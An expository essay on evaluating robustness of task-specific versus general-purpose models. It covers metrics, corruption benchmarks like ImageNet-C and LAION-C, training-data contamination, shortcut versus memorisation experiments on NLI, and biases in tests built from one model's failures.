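# Choosing between general-purpose and task-specific models for robustness benchmarks

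## What a robustness benchmark measures and which models it can test

A robustness benchmark is a fixed procedure that scores how well a machine-learning model's performance holds up when its inputs change in specified ways. The change may be accidental, such as a blurred photograph or a misspelt question, or deliberate, made by someone who wants the model to fail. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare training methods and rank models. A firm can also use one as evidence that a system is fit to deploy, but the score then has to meet some extra conditions.

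The builders of a benchmark must choose which models to test. The candidates range from small models trained for one task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, to general-purpose models that follow many kinds of written instructions. The choice depends partly on cost and access, but it also changes what the scores mean.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines robustness as a system's ability to keep up its performance "under a variety of circumstances". It does not specify which circumstances, or how much loss is acceptable. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness using four parts: a target that should stay stable (usually the model's accuracy in use), a modifier that changes (usually the inputs), a domain (the range of changes under consideration) and a tolerance. The model is robust if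 no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. They would set a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A claim that a model is robust can be checked only once these parts are specified, as in "this model loses at most two points of accuracy when the clinic changes its cameras".

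### Four kinds of change

A *natural distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and later data that nobody engineered. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. But in a field study in Thai clinics, poor lighting kept it from grading many of the images.

A *corruption* is damage that a program applies to an existing input. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set of corrupted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It has 15 types of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, each at five levels of severity.

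*Meaning-preserving rewording* applies to text. For example, "Where is my parcel?" becomes "my parcel hasnt turned up, any idea where it is", and a model that sorts customer messages should file both under deliveries. In *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count typing errors and altered phrasing among the natural variations an evaluation should cover.

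An *adversarial attack* is a search for input changes, within set limits, that make a model fail. In a medical example from Freiesleben and Grote, an attacker adds noise invisible to humans to a picture of a mole, and the classifier reports a malignant tumour with high confidence.

The categories overlap. TextFooler, an attack that Yuan and colleagues describe, changes key words in a sentence while keeping its meaning, and searches for changes that mislead the model. The result may read like something a customer would write, but it is an attack, since the algorithm chose that wording because the model failed on it.

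Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in terms of averages and worst cases. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. Then

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

The upper formula is the model's accuracy averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions. The lower one is its accuracy under the most damaging change $\delta$ with size below a budget $b$. The average can use the same altered images for every model, but the minimum requires a new search for the most damaging change to each model's accuracy, and a weak search overestimates the model's worst-case accuracy.

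For images, robustness to one kind of change mostly doesn't bring robustness to others, so a designer can't just test whichever kind is easiest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including corruptions and attacks, often carried over little or not at all to new, unmodified photographs. Models hardened against small pixel attacks were a partial exception. They coped better than their ordinary accuracy predicted with the tiny differences between neighbouring video frames, but on average they classified the most troublesome frames less accurately than comparable models without the hardening.

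### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. The benchmark's designers then make a claim about that phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

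A robustness benchmark has a few more parts. ImageNet-C shows them all:

- The **task** is to name the object in a photograph.
- The **clean test set** is ImageNet's validation images as they stand.
- The **changed test set** is the same images with the corruptions applied. (LAION-C, a later benchmark, uses distortions meant to be unfamiliar to models trained on images from the web.)
- The **model under test** is any image classifier.
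- The **way of adapting the model to the task** is training on ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich permit extra training data, but they discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers to disclose it.
- The **metric** is an error rate, scaled against that of an older network.

The metric needs to be chosen carefully because the obvious candidates give different results. *Shifted accuracy* is accuracy on the changed test set. The *drop* is clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) similarly defines robustness as the difference between a system's performance with and without a perturbation. *Retained accuracy* is shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

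In a hypothetical test, two models sort customer messages into ten equally common categories, first in the customers' own words and then reworded.

| | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 51% | 9 points | 85% |
| Model B | 96% | 84% | 12 points | 87.5% |

Which model looks more robust depends on the measure. Model B files 84% of the reworded messages correctly, compared with 51% for Model A. A has the smaller drop in accuracy, 9 percentage points compared with B's 12, but B retains a larger share of its original accuracy, 87.5% compared with 85%. A does better on the relative increase in errors, since its error rate rises from 40% to 49% while B's quadruples from 4% to 16%.

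Retained accuracy and shifted accuracy can also rank models differently. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model's shifted accuracy is one point higher, but its drop is larger (14 points against 5) and its retained accuracy is lower (about 84% against 94%).

Shifted accuracy matters most to someone choosing a model to sort future messages. Someone studying how gracefully models degrade needs the drop or the retained share, but both can make a useless model look robust. A program that picks one of the ten categories at random scores about 10% both before and after the rewording, so it has no drop and retains all of its accuracy.

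Real networks show the same disagreement. For each of the 15 corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. They then average the results, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error, so that only the added errors count, ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Taori and colleagues address this problem by measuring effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

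A metric can also measure only whether a model's answer stays the same, regardless of whether it is correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested ResNet-18, an image classifier, on sequences in which an image gradually changes scale. Its top answer changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### The candidate models

The standard task-specific models are fine-tuned versions of BERT, T5 and the Vision Transformer. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on labelled examples of a task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned the patterns of English by filling in hidden words, but it cannot classify film reviews until a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the whole network. T5, also from Google, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, and developers commonly fine-tune it too. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and processes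 them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words, and is usually fine-tuned on labelled images for one task.

OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions to judge how well a picture and a piece of text match. To classify a photograph, a user supplies candidate captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a bus", and takes the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model uses only the class names, without training examples for the task. The user can switch to a different set of classes by changing the captions.

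A prompted language model gets its task as a written instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples. Reasoning models are general-purpose models trained to generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Benchmark designers who test them also have to fix and report how much reasoning the models may generate.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, while its specialisation depends on how many tasks it can do without retraining. Small models tend to be specialised and large ones general, but a developer can fine-tune the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, to do nothing except label sentiment. One of the smaller versions of CLIP has about 150 million parameters, fewer than half as many as the larger BERT, yet it can sort photographs into whatever categories a user writes down. So if a small specialised model does worse than a large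 general one, it is impossible to tell from the result alone whether size or specialisation was responsible.

A firm can also fine-tune a general-purpose model, for example by training a large language model further on 50,000 of its own customer messages. The resulting model falls between general-purpose and task-specific, because it has one main job but broad earlier training. BERT also has broad earlier training, but the large language model could already do the job from an instruction before fine-tuning. An evaluator can therefore test it before and after fine-tuning to see how its robustness changed.

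### What a score can support

People use robustness benchmarks to support three different claims: that a training method improves robustness, that one model is more robust than another, and that a system in use is safe to rely on. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate part of this distinction with a model that detects COVID-19 in X-rays. Training on images with altered backgrounds may improve accuracy on unfamiliar scanners. It takes an audit to answer the separate question of whether the finished model is accurate on the scanners it will be used with.

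Each of these claims needs **validity**, the degree to which a score supports the claim made from it. A fog filter is a fair test of whether a method helps against fog, but it is weak evidence about ordinary variation in photographs, given how little transfer Taori and colleagues found. Validity also suffers when a test also measures something other than its target. If the metric accepts only the exact word "positive" and a language model replies "mostly favourable" after a rewording, the score falls even though the model may have understood the review. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found exact matching in 81.3% of them, while only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Repeating the test does not fix this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still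 miss much of what it is supposed to cover.

**Comparability** is the degree to which a difference between two scores reflects a difference in robustness rather than in test conditions. Experimenters can achieve it for a claim about a training method by training the same network with and without the method, holding everything else fixed, and repeating the comparison from several random starting points. Most researchers can afford to do this with BERT but not with the largest models, which is a major reason to test small ones.

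Claims about two existing models are harder, because the models have different training data and often need different adaptation. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of T5 and one of Anthropic's models shared no datasets. They standardised the comparison by running 30 language models on a common core of tasks and controlling how each model received the task. Standardising helps, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure to everything is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. That seems right here, because one fixed prompt may suit one language model's training and not another's, and a fine-tuned BERT classifier needs no instruction. Differences in scores may also be noise, but only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates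 or statistical tests when comparing results.

A claim that a system is safe to rely on also depends on **fidelity to deployment**, the degree to which the tested model, inputs and conditions match those of the system in use. NIST describes validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and calls for test sets that represent the expected conditions. Fidelity can conflict with comparability. Liang and colleagues control for adaptation because they want to evaluate the language model rather than a system built for one scenario. A firm's message sorter is such a system, with its own prompt and filters and perhaps its own fine-tuning, and customers use the whole system.

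Even when testing the right system, an evaluator needs to know what inputs it will receive in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant inputs occur in practice, and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied deployment risk. For example, suppose two firms each receive 10,000 messages a day, and both of their sorters fail on 5% of oddly worded ones. If one message in a hundred is oddly worded at the first firm and one in ten at the second, the first sorter misfiles five of these messages a day and the second misfiles fifty. Whether fifty is too many depends on the firm's tolerance for errors, a threshold that ImageNet-C, for example, leaves the user to set.

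## When a test is new to one model and familiar to another

A test is *out-of-distribution* for a model when its items come from a different source than the model's training data, so the term only makes sense when the model is specified. A folder of pencil sketches is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on photographs, but it is not unusual for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, many of them drawings.

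In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) counted how many test images had a near duplicate in each of two training sets, ImageNet's and LAION-400M. A near duplicate is a copy that differs only by a small shift or crop. LAION-400M is an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, which researchers use to train public versions of CLIP.

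| Test set | Near duplicate in ImageNet's training images | Near duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of ImageNet's classes) | 0.04% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 2.67% | 0.14% |

The drawings overlap more with the web data, and the ordinary photographs overlap more with ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt (2025) argue in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that ImageNet's pictures are stereotypical and overly simple examples of their classes. If so, even the clean half of a robustness test may suit one model better than the other.

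Mayilvahanan and colleagues also gave every test image a familiarity score:

$$s_{\text{test}}(t, D) = \max_{x \in D} s(t, x)$$

The score of a test image $t$ is $\max_{x \in D} s(t,x)$, its similarity to the closest image in the training set $D$, where $s$ is similarity in content and style as computed by a CLIP network. The score therefore depends on $D$. CLIP correctly named 35% of the sketches that scored about 0.38 against LAION, and up to 69% of those with near-exact copies there. Unfamiliar sketches may also be harder to recognise, so we can't tell from the correlation alone how much the exposure helped.

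### The argument against ImageNet-C for web-trained models

ImageNet-C's corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. People easily handle an Instagram filter they have never seen, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test how networks handle similarly *novel* corruptions.

The argument that ImageNet-C no longer does this for web-trained models has four premises:

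1. The purpose of an ImageNet-C score is to show how a model copes with corruptions it did not meet in training.
2. A classifier trained on ImageNet did not meet them.
3. A model trained on web images did.
4. Meeting a corruption in training raises a model's score on that corruption without making the model much better at handling new ones.

If all four hold, the same score measures generalisation in the ImageNet classifier and, at least partly, recall in the web-trained model. Recall here means reusing what the model learned from similar images, not necessarily remembering a particular picture. A benchmark designer who wants to study generalisation would then have a good reason to test models with small, known training sets.

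The first premise is true only for some uses of the benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich also hoped to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the test is new to the model. Someone operating an outdoor camera, for example, would want a model that had learned from foggy pictures.

The second is mostly true, but it depends on the training recipe as well as the dataset. Developers often add altered copies of images during training, which is called data augmentation. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier finding that augmentations proposed to increase robustness worked only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. With a small classifier, the tester can at least check the training recipe for augmentations that resemble the test.

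For the third premise, Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures. Their search shows that LAION contains such pictures, but not how common they are.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Hendrycks and Dietterich had some evidence for it in 2019 from earlier researchers, who had fine-tuned networks on one type of blur and found that this was not enough for the networks to handle other blurs. Better evidence comes from a benchmark with deliberately strange distortions and from two experiments that retrained CLIP.

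### LAION-C, a test designed to be new

Li and colleagues built LAION-C as a replacement for ImageNet-C that would be unfamiliar even to models trained on LAION. It has six synthetic distortions, each at five intensities:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
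- **Vertical Lines** redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** changes the brightness of the cells of a 14-by-14 grid in a checkerboard pattern.

They applied these to 273 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, which gave 131,040 test images. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

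The team ran 58 vision models on the images. Most of the web-trained models had since been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so by the time of the test they were classifiers rather than general-purpose models. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received a written list of the 16 categories and had to answer with one word. To save effort, the team gave them a sample of 48,000 images. Nineteen students also took the test in a darkened booth. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, for a total of 11,400 trials.

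Li and colleagues offer three checks that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to a LAION-trained model. One is the search already described, which turned up ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION. It would be good to know whether the same search also turns up photo mosaics and glitch art, since people post both online.

They also compared the models' scores on LAION-C with those on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. The ImageNet-C scores had levelled off near the top, while the LAION-C scores were lower and more spread out. Li and colleagues reason that a test that is much harder for the same models is probably further from their training data. This is weak evidence, because a test can be hard without being new, and they chose distortions that gave models trouble and tuned the top intensity until either people or a standard Vision Transformer scored no better than chance.

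The remaining check uses the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which measures how different two collections of images are. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. For each collection, the tester computes the average features $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. Then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

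Two collections whose features have the same average and covariance have a distance of zero. With features from a CLIP-trained network, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but it doesn't rule out similar images in LAION, because the distance between whole collections can be large even if a few thousand training images closely match the test.

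All of these checks use LAION as the reference. The two highest-scoring models, from the EVA family, did their broad training on other merged datasets, and OpenAI and Google haven't published the training data for GPT-4o and Gemini. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that LAION-C is new to these models.

| Model or person | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | Accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| EVA (giant), broad pre-training | 89.8% | 67.5% |
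| ViT-Huge, pre-trained on LAION | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| Best human participant | – | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% |
| ViT-Base, trained only on ImageNet collections | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| Average human participant | – | 47.0% |
| ViT-Base, pre-trained on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% |

The best models beat the best person overall, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models really have become better at handling unexpected input. Web data was no guarantee of this, however. The two ViT-Base models are almost equally accurate on clean photographs, yet the one pre-trained on LAION did 11 points worse on LAION-C. (It also cuts images into coarser patches, which may be part of the reason.)

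The new test also ranks some models differently. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks' rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, about one pair of models in six swaps places.

Some of the high scores may not reflect object recognition. The Stickers distortion hides between 66% and 92% of the object, yet the leading EVA model still got 53.4% right, against 35.7% for the best person. Li and colleagues suspect that models guess from the visible background. People still did slightly better than the models on the Mosaic and Glitched distortions.

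To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-Huge model on about 336,000 other photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed. This is also the most direct evidence for the fourth premise's claim that exposure raises scores, because it compares the same network before and after exposure. But the fine-tuning used exactly the distortions in the test, so the incidental fog and blur in web data presumably help less.

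LAION-C distorts images in ways a deployed system will not encounter, such as covering them with 600 stars and squares, which is an obvious objection to using it. Li and colleagues reply that web-trained models have probably met every realistic corruption already, so a test that is new to them has to be artificial. They present the score as a proxy for how well a model will handle challenges nobody has foreseen.

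The reply justifies using LAION-C only to compare how well models generalise to strange distortions. To predict performance in use, a tester would also need evidence that models that cope better with stickers and stripes also cope better with the problems that arise in practice. Taori and colleagues found weak transfer between artificial and natural changes, which gives little reason to assume this. Small classifiers are easier to test in this respect because fog is both realistic and new to a model trained on clear photographs, whereas a tester of web-trained models often has to choose between realism and novelty.

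### Retraining CLIP without the familiar images

LAION is public, so researchers can remove the familiar images from it and retrain CLIP to measure the effect. The two studies that did this removed different images and got quite different results.

In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed redundant images from LAION, which left 199 million, and then added ImageNet's training images. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that one. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the data, and left a training set no more similar to the test than ImageNet is.

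Deleting the close matches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on clean photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points before the deletion and 31 after it, so the close matches explain roughly 15% of the original advantage. On four other ImageNet test sets, all photographs, similar deletions changed accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms.

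The deletion still left many drawings in the data. If the test contained a sketch of a particular dog, the procedure removed sketches much like it but kept sketches of cats, chairs and most other dogs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) later estimated that at least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned 2023 dataset was *renditions* (drawings, paintings, clip art and the like). They distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near copies of test items, from domain contamination, where they contain other items in the same style.

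To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions and set a strict threshold for both. This produced LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million photographs. They trained separate CLIP models on it and on two other sets of the same size, then tested all three models on benchmarks after removing images in the wrong style.

| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
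|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The strict threshold also removed collages and other ambiguous images, which the random sample still contained, so their absence could have contributed to the loss. However, adding only clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy (second row).

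The two results are compatible, although the 2024 paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but they don't have to be near copies of the test drawings. After the 2023 deletions, it may have recognised sketches of dogs by combining what it had learned from sketches of other things and from photographs of dogs. That is a kind of generalisation, but a much smaller step than recognising a sketch after training only on photographs.

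Familiarity with the style thus explains most of CLIP's advantage on drawings, and near copies explain little of it. It is less clear whether familiarity also explains CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs. The model trained only on photographs kept CLIP's usual effective robustness on them, so that robustness didn't come from training on drawings, but LAION-Natural presumably contains plenty of unusual photographs too. The 2023 study points out that these would be hard to remove, because it is unclear what distinguishes the test photographs from other photographs.

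The 2024 experiments used at most 57 million images, far fewer than the original CLIP, although the loss on renditions was about the same at every size from 4 million up. Both studies removed images by similarity or style, not by fog or blur, so they make it plausible that exposure inflates ImageNet-C scores but don't measure by how much.

### Familiar text and the "Shortcuts or Memorisation?" experiments

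Language models are trained on so much of the web that their training data may well include items from a public test, or near copies of them. This is called *contamination*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pre-training data, yet fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change. It adds that, for language models, a shift can also mean a new dialect, law or software interface.

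Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for this effect in tests of natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used MNLI, an old and widely copied test, and ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models.

Their alterations include removing all nouns and shuffling the words. Without nouns, the premise "The shop sold fresh bread" becomes "The sold fresh" and the hypothesis "The shop never sold food" becomes "The never sold". These changes destroy much of what a human reader needs, so a steady score is suspicious, whereas in most robustness tests the correct answer stays the same and a steady score is a good sign.

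The model may have memorised the item and recognised what is left of it, or it may be using a shortcut, such as the fact that hypotheses containing "never" tend to be contradictions.

The experiment covered fine-tuned encoders (BERT and three relatives, including RoBERTa) and eight large language models. Four of these had downloadable weights, and the other four ran on a provider's servers. One of the hosted models, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. The rest answered directly. To compare them, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis computed the share of above-chance performance that each model kept:

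$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores before and after the change, and $c$ is the score from guessing, which is 33.3% with three possible answers. Removing the nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 87.8% to 72.8%. It kept 83% of its accuracy, but only 72% of its accuracy above chance. Subtracting chance also stops a program that guesses from looking perfectly robust, since it has no accuracy above chance to retain.

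Altered text also pushed language models towards a single answer. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of the MNLI items. Part of its lost accuracy came from this lopsided preference, and the remaining words may still have told it something. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the preference with *centred accuracy*. If $z_{i,a}$ is the model's score for answer $a$ on item $i$, and $\bar z_a$ is the average score for that answer over all items with the same alteration, the corrected answer is

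$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_a \,(z_{i,a} - \bar z_a)$$

The correction doesn't require correct labels, and it can change the result considerably. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI by raw accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. But users get the raw answers, so the raw figure is closer to what they would experience. The correction also requires the model's answer scores, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis couldn't get for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7.

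| Model | R on MNLI without nouns | R on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (a larger version for ANLI) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 (raw accuracy) | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning (raw accuracy, 400 items per test) | 43% | 38% |

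Every model that answered directly, from small fine-tuned encoders to large prompted models, kept much more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data and have nearly the same MNLI results, although one is more than four times the size of the other. Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, is the exception to the MNLI-ANLI pattern, but one model tested on 400 items isn't enough evidence that reasoning models in general behave differently.

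If memorisation were the explanation, models should do better on items they had seen. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found 21% of MNLI's premises and over 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, whose premises come from Wikipedia. They found only 1–4% of long hypotheses. They then compared how well models did on items whose premises they had found and on items whose premises they had not, across four models, four tests and five alterations. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction. Chance alone would produce about four.

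To look for shortcuts, they trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It got 54.3% of MNLI right, well above the 33.3% expected from guessing. They labeled the items it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". When the nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not" and "never", it lost more on the easy items than on the hard ones. The other OLMo model and Qwen followed the same pattern, but the hosted models did not.

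The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items. Their premises are Wikipedia sentences written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have trained on them, so memorisation can't explain the results. For most of the premises, two other language models wrote hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions that ruled out the known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight tested language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items.

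The new items are few, and volunteers who weren't native speakers checked them, mostly one person per item. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the same pattern in eight models is hard to attribute to noise.

A robustness score on MNLI can mislead even without contamination. Choosing a small model doesn't help, because RoBERTa learned the cues from MNLI's own training set and looked the most robust. A designer needs to use a different test, or at least report how well a hypothesis-only classifier does on MNLI.

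General-purpose models can also look robust because they already know the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. Without the passage, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how reliably they scored "yes" higher on questions where it was correct than on questions where it was not. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that the models had memorised the questions, and the most likely source of the remaining performance is general biomedical knowledge. That knowledge is useful to someone who wants correct answers, but it makes the score close to worthless as evidence that a model reads damaged documents reliably.

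### What open training data lets a tester check

When the training data is open, a tester can count the test items that appear in it and compare results on seen and unseen items. They can also delete the suspicious material and retrain, as both CLIP studies did. Retraining gives the best evidence because it changes the exposure itself, but each CLIP run took several days on a machine with up to eight high-end processors. Almost no one could do the same with a frontier language model.

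Open data can also correct false alarms. One common contamination test, Min-K%++, takes the words in a passage to which a model assigns the lowest probabilities and treats unusually high values as a sign of exposure. It flagged the first two rounds of ANLI for OLMo 3 32B. The search of the training data suggested that this was because the model had been trained on the Wikipedia passages, but rarely on the test questions. Another test hides a word and treats filling it in exactly as a sign of exposure. On the sentence-pair tests, Qwen filled in 43–70% of the hidden words exactly, but the rate fell to 23–35% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item.

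Searches of training data can also miss test material. The OLMo search used an index of the previous version's data, sampled two 13-word runs per sentence or passage, and could find only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrased copy. It is also closer to the 2023 CLIP study than to the 2024 one, because it can't detect training examples that share only the test's style. A language model could have been trained on thousands of inference exercises in MNLI's style that never share 13 consecutive words with the test, and none of these studies retrained a language model without such exercises.

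For a closed model, the tester has only the indirect signs, the developer's stated cut-off date for training data, and new test items. New items are the best of these and needn't cost much. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis spent $126 on hosted models, including the cost of writing the hypotheses. But new items become less useful once they are public. The 368 items stay private until the paper is published, and after that any developer's web crawl can pick them up.

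## Tests built from the failures of one model

A test item can be new to every model and still be unfair to one of them, because designers often use a model to build the test. They may run the model on a large pool of items and keep only the ones it gets wrong, or pay people to write items until it makes a mistake. They may also use software to alter existing inputs, either by searching for wording that makes a chosen model fail or by asking a language model for rewrites, as the language benchmark FLUKE did with GPT-4o.

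Researchers have often built these tests using a small model that was standard at the time, such as BERT or ResNet-50. This becomes a problem when someone later uses such a test to compare models of that kind with general-purpose ones.

### The selection effect

Suppose a designer has 1,000 reworded customer messages, and models A and B each sort 80% of them correctly. The designer wants a harder test and keeps only the 200 messages that A gets wrong. A now scores 0%, whatever its merits. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of messages that A and B get wrong, then

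$$\text{B's score on the kept messages} = 1 - \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A|}$$

| How B's errors relate to A's | Kept messages that B gets wrong | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 of 200 | 0% | 80% |
| Half of B's errors are among the kept messages | 100 of 200 | 0% | 50% |
| Identical | 200 of 200 | 0% | 0% |

Models A and B are equally accurate on the full set of reworded messages, so any gap between them on the messages kept for the test shows only how little their errors overlap, not which model is more robust.

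Keeping only the messages that A got wrong can reverse a ranking. A much worse model that sorts half of all messages correctly, with errors independent of A's, would score about 50% on the kept messages, while A would score 0%.

### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced two image tests built from the failures of ResNet-50. One of them, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes.

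For the dragonfly class of ImageNet-A, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a wildlife photo-sharing website. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if any crop got the right label or if either classifier gave the right class more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. They then limited how often each mistake could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear pictures by hand. Those 80 are about one in a thousand of the downloads, so a score on ImageNet-A doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on dragonflies in general.

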